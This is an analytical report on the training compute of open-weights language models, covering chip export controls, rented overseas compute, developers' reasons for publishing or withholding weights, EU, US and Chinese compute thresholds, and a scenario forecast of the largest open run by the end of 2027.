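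In November, about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, according to Republic World. That is 16 times the number needed for the 90-day run. So the Chinese government, like the American one, is keeping chips from Chinese developers.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Its interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping them but did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, has since returned as chief executive.

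### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's AI compute. Among chips in clusters large enough to train leading models, the rented share is a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Nearly all the overseas capacity that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia.

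A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's rating is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 is rated at 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

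At 35% utilization, a cluster of that size would take more than four months to pre-train Kimi K2, which required 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 14 months, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 12 years. Splitting a run between several small sites probably wouldn't avoid the rule, which adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads.

Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. US officials will decide on requests case by case. The rule doesn't currently cover data centres in the United States. It also exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, and this exemption could become a large loophole.

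The rule's effect depends mostly on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks delays the growth of the country's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Smuggling could offset part of this delay. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

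Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' source says Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to double to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access, and that Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027. This suggests that in a shortage Moonshot would sooner train for longer or wait for chips than accept a much smaller model.

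Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is also late. The company designed it with about 3 trillion parameters and planned to release it in November, but one source expects the rule to delay it to early 2027 or later. Another cause is that American developers have become better at stopping Z.ai from training on their models' outputs. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

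### Training on Huawei chips

DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If the run succeeds, it would show that a developer can train a large model mainly on Chinese hardware.

Huawei's chips are much slower than Nvidia's. David Feith testified to Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips have five to eight times the performance of Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The Institute for Progress expects no Huawei chip to match Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027.

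Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far fewer than its customers want. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei's output for the year will be equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, compared with 6.9 million for US production. Huawei tries to compensate by linking large numbers of chips, but one of China's largest data centres, which holds many Huawei chips, has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one.

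Reliability probably matters more for a single run than Huawei's total chip output. Huawei's chips for 2026 could together do far more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but a developer needs tens of thousands or more of them to work as one machine for months. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin quotes, considers 2027 the critical year for finding out whether they can. He says that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting to Huawei's systems, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips.

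### Do developers run out of chips, money or time on them first?

Alibaba is the clearest case of a developer limited by export controls. Together with ByteDance, it applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in its own data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials returned the applications without a decision, according to ChinaTalk. The two companies could evidently afford far more computing power than they were allowed. The *Hindustan Times* reported that engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said shortages had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year.

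There is a good case that money was the tighter limit for the smaller companies until November 2026. China's rented chips alone could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days at 35% utilization, so the country had enough hardware for a much larger open run than any developer attempted. None of the open Chinese models with a compute estimate seems to have used more than about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Startups also had access to some of the best chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis that found numerical traces of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers.

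Limits on chip access and capital are hard to separate, because scarce chips cost more to rent and startups have to outbid companies like ByteDance for them. Chan attributes the startups' lack of compute to both export controls and limited capital. The new rule probably makes chip access the tighter limit for Moonshot. According to The Business Times' source, the company could not make up the loss with capacity inside China.

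Serving users takes chips that a developer could use for training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, as Krywko reports, and it limited usage again in October after an update. In mid-November, DeepSeek restricted its chatbot to free up chips for training. Publishing the weights eases the conflict somewhat because other companies can serve the model on their own hardware, but the developer earns less from those users.

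### Why the cost of serving keeps active parameters low

A model with more active parameters takes more computation per token to serve. On the same chips and at the same utilization, a developer could serve less than half as many tokens with Kimi K3 as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This gives developers who are short of chips another reason to keep models sparse and train them on many tokens per parameter.

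That choice also limits how much pre-training compute they can use. At V4-Pro's active size, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need 340 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as DeepSeek used. At K3's active size, it would need 160 trillion. The most that any developer in Tramel's list has reported using is 40 trillion. A 10²⁶ FLOP run on that many tokens would need a model with 417 billion active parameters, and each token would cost four times as much to serve as K3's.

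Reinforcement learning can use more compute without making the finished model larger. But at 10 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model of V4-Pro's size would have to process about 200 trillion tokens of its own output to use 10²⁶ FLOP. This would also take many more chip-hours than pre-training with the same compute, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text.

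## Why developers publish or withhold the weights of their largest models

The largest open-weights training run is only the largest whose developer chose to publish the weights, so this record can stay the same even as developers train larger models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI similarly says that the capability gap between open models and the frontier depends a lot on which companies choose to be open.

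Of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025 as trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, only four appear to have downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-2, Mistral Large 2 and Nemotron-4 340B.

One developer's decision to publish or withhold weights can change the measured growth rate. If xAI had published Grok 3's weights in February 2026, as Musk's original timetable implied, the training-compute record for open-weights models would have risen 9- to 12-fold in 19 months. This growth of 4- to 5-fold a year, about the same as for frontier language models, would have required no new training.

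The plateau in open-weights training compute since July 2024 has different causes at different companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of most of their flagship models, but their training runs are smaller than the open-weights record. Meta and xAI have carried out runs larger than the record and withheld the weights.

| Model | Training FLOP | What the developer did with the weights |
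|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3.5 to 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Promised them, but has apparently not released them |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ (preliminary) | Announced the model, but never released them |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Released them at launch |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Released them a year after launch |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.1 × 10²⁵, if trained on 36 trillion tokens | Released a text-only version |
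| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | Kept them |

### Meta, xAI, Alibaba and Baidu

Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. According to Ho, Zuckerberg argued that open models protect users' privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and improve because outside developers work on them.

In 2025, Meta announced but never released Llama 4 Behemoth, which would have replaced Llama 3.1 405B as the open-weights model trained with the most compute. Ho cites reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model. Such a decision could reflect a change in Meta's views on openness, but a developer may also drop a model because it performs worse than hoped.

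The change became clearer in April 2026, when Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and said it would "eventually" offer open versions of its new generation. Meta returned to open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, but not at the scale of the largest open training runs. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, gives Muse Glimmer as an example of a model small enough for a personal device. Even with 30 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, such a model would take 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's total.

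xAI publishes old models. When Grok-2's weights came out in August 2025, the company was already selling access to Grok 4, which took about 17 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Any developer whose runs grow quickly will fall short of the frontier if it waits. With fivefold annual growth, a one-year delay means publishing a model with a fifth of the compute of the newest one.

Alibaba has changed its approach to publishing the weights of its largest models more than once. In 2025 it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max but published those of the smaller Qwen3-235B. In 2026 it withheld the weights of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max, and again published smaller models from the same generation.

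Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. In the model card, its Qwen team calls this the first open release of a Max-class model. The downloadable version can't process images, always reasons before answering, and handles about 262,000 tokens of text unless the user extends the window. The version that Alibaba hosts has none of these limits.

The card also lists 95 billion active parameters. At that size, Alibaba would have needed about 67 trillion tokens to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, so the release probably did not set a new record.

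Alibaba resumed withholding its flagship model's weights in November, with Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the new model also has 2.4 trillion parameters, and contrasts it with earlier flagships whose weights were open. Among the Max models, however, only Qwen3.8-Max has had open weights. Alibaba plans to make smaller Qwen4 models available soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

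Baidu was committed to closed models until DeepSeek-R1 came out. It then published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and, according to Ho, cited DeepSeek as a reason.

### What a developer gains by publishing

The most common argument for publishing weights is that more people will use the model. Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models and over 300,000 derivatives, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that a congressional investigation found large American companies among the users: Airbnb uses Qwen for customer support, and Anysphere built the main model for its Cursor coding tool on one of Moonshot's models.

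But a developer can win users without publishing its largest model. Lambert found that among the largest open models, competitors' models are adopted far more than Qwen's, so Qwen's popularity must come mostly from its smaller models. He also found that only the most successful open models get used at all. That gives a newcomer such as Moonshot more reason to publish its best model than Alibaba has.

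Publishing also lets a developer use other companies' chips. Kyle Chan told Krywko that open weights "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". He thinks US export controls make this more attractive to Chinese developers but don't fully explain their choice to publish. The capacity shortage after Kimi K3's launch probably wasn't Moonshot's original reason for publishing the weights, since the company had already promised them and had published earlier flagships.

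A company that sells chips or cloud services can profit from a model it gives away. Nvidia gains when anyone runs an open model on its hardware, although its own open models have stayed below the training compute record since Llama 3.1 405B passed Nemotron-4 340B. Cloud companies have a mixed incentive, because customers can run an open model on a competitor's servers. The newsletter AI Central connects Alibaba's closed models of early 2026 to the company's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* also concludes that Alibaba was putting revenue ahead of wide adoption, and notes that the Qwen team's leadership had changed.

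### Why developers withhold weights

Published weights help competitors as well as customers. A rival can host the model at a lower price, or generate unlimited data with it to train another model (distillation), since the developer can't block an account on someone else's server. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites fear of distillation as one reason leading American companies don't publish even their older models. It proposes that these companies commit to regular open releases in exchange for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

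Competition can also lead developers to publish their weights, as Baidu's reversal shows. When a strong free model is available, few customers will pay for a slightly weaker closed one.

Misuse has become a more prominent reason to withhold weights in 2026. Users can often remove an open model's safeguards, and a developer that discovers a problem can't recall the copies. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. They also report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before release. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August.

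These examples suggest that developers can respond to misuse without closing a model. Misuse may not explain why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max. Alibaba added stronger security measures to the model, but it had kept several earlier flagships closed when it had obvious commercial reasons to do so.

Chinese state policy supports both openness and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July 2026 speech and, in his next point, called for AI to remain secure and controllable. The same month, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the best models.

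There is little sign that the Chinese government ordered developers to withhold the weights of earlier models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot published major models shortly after Alibaba began withholding its own in the spring. Those releases would be hard to explain if the government had wanted flagship models closed.

### Licences that limit revenue

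In 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba began to publish large models under licences that charge the biggest commercial users.

Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max requires the largest products to credit the model, at the same thresholds as Kimi K2's licence, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. A company that sells access to the model or sells a work assistant built on it needs a separate licence if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any twelve months. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B has a standard permissive licence without these conditions.

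Kimi K3's terms seem to be stricter. Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models* cites a Reuters report that companies with more than $20 million in annual sales must reach an agreement with Moonshot and may have to pay up to 30% of their revenue from the model.

Payments on that scale could cover a substantial part of the training cost. If Moonshot trained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, renting the chips for pre-training would have cost roughly 25 to 50 million dollars, assuming 35% utilization and a price of 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour. At the 30% rate, outside hosts would need to earn about 85 to 170 million dollars from K3 for their fees to cover that cost. A developer that can collect such fees gives up less by publishing, so these licences may lead some developers to publish large models they would otherwise withhold.

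### The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

Developers of free and open-source models below the threshold don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

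A model with systemic risk loses these exemptions, even if its weights are freely available. Its developer must also test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. Reducing these risks is harder for an open model, because the developer no longer controls how people use it.

Publishing the weights isn't enough to qualify for the exemptions. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that set limits based on the number of users or that require a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Qwen3.8-Max's licence requires one, and K3's appears to, so both models would probably be ineligible even if they had been trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

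The EU counts compute more broadly than most databases do. Its total includes pre-training, fine-tuning, the generation of synthetic training data, and any later training of the same model by its developer. Under the guidelines, developers can calculate the total from hardware use or from a formula such as 6ND, with an error of up to 30%.

When someone other than the developer fine-tunes a model, the result usually doesn't count as a new model with the full compute total. Under the guidelines, an outside company takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than most developers have used to train an entire open model.

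The table shows how close the leading open models are to the threshold. For models whose pre-training compute falls below it, the last column gives the amount of reinforcement learning that would make up the difference, assuming 10 FLOP per active parameter per token.

| Model | Pre-training FLOP | What puts it above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Already above |
| Grok-2 | 1.2 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Already above on either estimate |
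| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Already above |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Already above |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Undisclosed | More than 17.5 trillion training tokens |
| Kimi K3 | Undisclosed | More than 16 trillion training tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 13 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning |

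V4-Pro is the hardest to classify. Its pre-training compute is only 3% below the threshold, so a moderate amount of post-training or synthetic data would put it over. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models before merging them, and the compute for those should count too. The model is therefore probably above the threshold by the EU's method, although most databases list it below.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

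### Thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers of these models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

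No open-weights model with a public estimate reaches that level. Grok 3 would be above it if xAI published the weights.

U.S. federal proposals have focused on the use of Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials are considering making American companies disclose when they use Chinese AI, but have not restricted Chinese developers. Two House committee chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would instead promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). None of these measures limits the size of an open training run.

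### China's draft export rules

China's commerce and science ministries proposed the most direct rule on open weights on 16 October 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), developers would need an export licence for the weights and core technology of any model that meets at least one of three conditions: training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

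The rule's limit of 2 trillion parameters affects open developers much sooner than its compute limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but probably took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. ChinaTalk considers total parameters the better proxy for the leading Chinese models, because training compute understates how capable sparse models are. It also warns that developers could avoid the rule by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters. They could keep training compute the same by activating a larger share of the parameters for each token.

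The draft rule would not necessarily stop open releases. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government plans to offer automatic licences for open-source AI and to exempt technology that is already public. According to ChinaTalk, this exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Selling access through an API would not require an export licence, so keeping a model closed would still involve less paperwork.

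The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) stresses in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* that the licensing rules were still a draft in mid-November. But a temporary duty to register exports, including licences for foreigners to use model weights, took effect immediately. The state-media account 玉渊谭天 reports in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and gone ahead with open releases.

### Have the thresholds changed the size of any run?

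If developers were limiting training runs to avoid the EU's duties, several open models should have totals just below 10²⁵ FLOP. Only V4-Pro does, and DeepSeek would have had to keep post-training unusually small to stay under that threshold. The shortage of chips and the cost of serving users explain the model's size at least as well as the EU's duties do.

Other developers exceeded the threshold. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 2, trained using about twice the threshold amount of compute, in July 2024, after the EU had adopted the Act. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max probably exceeded the threshold in 2026, when the Act's duties already applied to new models.

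The 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds can't explain the plateau in open training compute, because no open developer except xAI is known to have trained a model with that much compute. xAI trained Grok 3 before California passed its law, so the law's threshold can't have affected that run.

China's rule is too recent to have influenced the size of a finished flagship. Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max a month after the draft appeared, which is consistent with regulation affecting release decisions, but it had already kept earlier flagships closed without the rule. Z.ai's design for GLM-5.5 also exceeds the 2-trillion limit, but the sources cited by The Business Times give other reasons for its delay.

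## How to forecast the next largest open training run

The training-compute record for open-weights models could rise in two ways by the end of 2027. A developer could train and publish a model with more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, or a company could publish one it has already trained. Growth rates help predict only new training runs, so a forecast also needs a separate estimate of the chance that a company releases an existing model.

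### Writing a question with a clear answer

The forecaster should fix the question and its rules in advance so that people can agree afterwards on whether the forecast was right. A suitable question for the largest-run series is "What will be the highest training compute, in FLOP, of any language model whose weights the public can download by the end of 31 December 2027, UTC?"

| Point to settle | Suggested rule | Case that shows the need for it |
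|---|---|---|
| Series | Count the largest run, whatever its test scores | DeepSeek-V3 led in capability with a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute |
| Release date | Use the day the weights become available | xAI launched Grok-2 a year before publishing its weights |
| Source | Use Epoch AI's database on 31 March 2028 | Epoch AI needs time to add models released in December |
| No estimate | Apply 6ND to the developer's own figures | Epoch AI gives no figure for GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6 |
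| Revisions | Use the latest figure for every model, old or new | Epoch AI has published two figures for Grok 3 |
| Derivatives | Count them only if the base model's developer made them | Hermes 2 Theta owes nearly all its compute to Meta |

Even the release date can be ambiguous. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates the release of Kimi K3's weights to 26 July, while *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026) gives 27 July. The difference may come from time zones, so the question specifies UTC.

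Missing estimates are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's data explorer shows only models with an estimate, so a record-breaking model might not appear there if its developer disclosed too little. The 6ND rule doesn't help when the developer keeps the token count secret, as with K3. A forecast of the database's highest figure therefore has to account for what developers will disclose.

Yes-or-no questions work best with thresholds well away from existing estimates. If xAI published Grok 3's weights, the answer to a question about exceeding 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would depend on which of Epoch AI's two estimates was used, 3.5 × 10²⁶ or 4.6 × 10²⁶. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁶ avoids this problem. A threshold of 4 × 10²⁵ is also poor, because a small upward revision could push Llama 3.1 405B over it without any new release.

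### Choosing a base and a growth rate

The simplest projection is

C = C₀ × gᵗ

where C₀ is the compute of a recent run, g is the growth factor per year and t is the number of years from that run to the forecast date. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good starting point because DeepSeek published both its active parameters and its training tokens. It used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and came out 20 months before the end of 2027.

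If training compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, as it did from DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, the projection is 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost exactly the total for Llama 3.1 405B, so its 2024 record could stand until 2028 on this trend. If compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, the pace of frontier language models, the projection is 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A newer, larger run should replace V4-Pro as the base. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max each have about twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro. They are two of the four Chinese open releases that Park lists between 27 July and 25 August 2026, and the other two are small "Flash" models. K3 used more compute than V4-Pro if Moonshot trained it on more than about 15.5 trillion tokens. It probably did, since it trained Kimi K2.5 on 30.5 trillion.

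| Base | Base FLOP | End of 2027 at 2.25 times a year | End of 2027 at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Kimi K3, 15.5 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3, 33 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Kimi K3, 40 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

With 15.5 trillion tokens, K3 has the same training compute as V4-Pro but gives lower projections, because it came out three months later and leaves less time for growth.

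The middle assumption of 33 trillion tokens, the same as V4-Pro's count, seems the most reasonable. Epoch AI's trend, in which tokens per active parameter grow 3.1-fold a year, is a poor guide to one very large model. Extending it from V4-Pro's ratio would imply 93 trillion tokens for K3, more than twice the highest count in Tramel's list. K3 would then already hold the record, with 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

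An open run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2027 if compute grew threefold a year from the 33-trillion-token base, or fourfold a year from V4-Pro.

The fivefold trend may weaken during the forecast period. Epoch AI expects training times to reach their useful limit in May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). If they stopped growing then and developers didn't add chips faster to compensate, the fivefold projections would fall by about a fifth. The US rule on rented chips is a more immediate reason to give fast growth a low weight, since Moonshot and Z.ai both reportedly expect delays.

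### Announced and reported runs

The largest reported run that could affect the forecast is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On 7 August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company was training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. According to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026), the report relied on three people familiar with the project, which was at an early stage, and the model's exact size would become clear only later.

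The FT report remains weak evidence. *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026), a Reuters story in The Standard, says that Reuters could not immediately verify the report and that ByteDance did not immediately comment. The Chinese outlet LatePost had earlier described discussions about a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, which might never lead to a release. Two weeks later, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) still gave the lower figure.

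Neither account of the Financial Times report mentions open weights. If ByteDance published the model, whether it set a compute record would depend on its active parameters and training tokens, which are both unknown. With K3's proportion of active parameters, a 10-trillion-parameter model would use 371 billion per token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens would take 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the current record. Training a 5-trillion-parameter version with V4-Pro's lower proportion on the same number of tokens would take 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than Llama 3.1 405B used.

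The same method gives about 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5, assuming that it is trained on 28.5 to 33 trillion tokens and that its proportion of active parameters is between those of K3 and GLM-5.

| Model | Basis for expecting it | Approximate FLOP | Promise of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's large model | Unnamed sources, unconfirmed by the company | 3 to 7 × 10²⁵ | None known |
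| GLM-5.5 | Unnamed sources, expected in early 2027 or later | 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ | None known, but Z.ai publishes most flagships |
| Kimi K4 | One unnamed source, possibly mid-2027 | Unknown | None known, but Moonshot publishes most flagships |
| DeepSeek-V5 | Unnamed sources, in training on Huawei chips | Unknown | None known, but DeepSeek publishes most flagships |
| Open versions of Meta's Muse models | Meta's own statement | Unknown | Yes, "eventually" |
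| Grok 3 | Already trained and launched | 3.5 to 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes, but overdue |

A developer that usually publishes its models is very likely to keep a dated promise to release one, as Moonshot AI did with K3. Musk's promise to release Grok 3 is much weaker evidence because the original date has passed. It still deserves some weight, since xAI eventually published both Grok-1 and Grok-2.

### A distribution for the end of 2027

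The forecast below combines three scenarios. The weights are illustrative, and anyone who disagrees with them can substitute others.

- Slow growth (70%): the largest new open run follows the 2.25-fold trend.
- Fast growth (15%): the largest new open run follows the fivefold trend.
- Release (15%): xAI publishes Grok 3, or another company publishes a model of similar size, and the record becomes 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

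Neither trend will hold exactly, so the forecast treats each growth projection as the middle of a range. It assumes a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 90% of outcomes within a factor of three of the projection. If S and F are the chances of a new run exceeding x FLOP under slow and fast growth, then for any x below Grok 3's total

P(record > x) ≈ 0.70 × S + 0.15 × F + 0.15

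The last term is 0.15 because a release would put the record above x in every case. For x = 10²⁶ and a starting point of K3 with 33 trillion tokens, S is 26% and F is 85%, which gives 0.70 × 0.26 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.15 = 46%.

The columns without a release divide its 15% between the growth scenarios in proportion to their weights.

| Record at the end of 2027 | V4-Pro base, no release | V4-Pro base, 15% chance of release | K3 base, no release | K3 base, 15% chance of release |
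|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.8 × 10²⁵ (a new record) | 58% | 64% | 83% | 85% |
| Above 10²⁶ | 18% | 30% | 36% | 46% |
| Above 3 × 10²⁶ | 2% | 17% | 6% | 20% |

The choice of base most affects the probability of a new record, while the probability of a very large run depends most on the chance of a release. Starting from K3, the release scenario accounts for three quarters of the 20% probability of a run above 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Doubling the scenario's weight to 30% raises that probability to 34%. Doubling the weight on fast growth instead, with the added weight taken from slow growth, raises it only to 24%.

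With K3 as the base, the median forecast is about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 80% interval runs from the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) to that of Grok 3 (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP), both of which already exist. Following xAI's release plans would help narrow the interval more than refining a growth rate.

The release scenario is simplified, because companies could release the weights of other closed models. Releasing Grok 4 would raise the record to 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while releasing Llama 4 Behemoth would raise it only to about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

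### Published forecasts and their record

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of large training runs, without separating open models from closed ones. It first uses hardware spending, computing power per dollar and training time to project the size of each year's largest run. It then estimates how many notable models will appear and how their compute will compare with the largest run, using the distribution since 2010. Random draws from that distribution give the number of models above each threshold.

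Epoch AI made three versions, which differ in spending, in the total number of models and in how many developers stay near the frontier.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

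The conservative version assumes that companies finish the clusters under construction and then stop increasing their spending because progress is disappointing. The aggressive version assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. Epoch AI first projected higher spending in its median and aggressive versions, but lowered those projections after calculating how much electricity all the training runs would need.

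The first median projection to reach its target date was 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, and it looks too high. The clearest examples of such models from 2025 are Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* also puts Claude Opus 4 above that threshold, but only on a speculative estimate.

The shortfall could be due to missing compute estimates as much as to a lack of large runs. Epoch AI based its projections on models with known compute, and closed developers have since disclosed too little for it to keep its estimates up to date. The same problem will make it hard to check the projection of 30 models by the start of 2027.

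The counts are hard to convert into a forecast for open models because open models become rarer as training compute increases. Open models made up 12% of Epoch AI's 2025 list of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Applying that share to the median projection gives three or four open models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but none was known by November 2026. Epoch AI counts a model as near the frontier if it used more than 10% of the largest run's compute, and even Llama 3.1 405B used less than 8% of Grok 4's.

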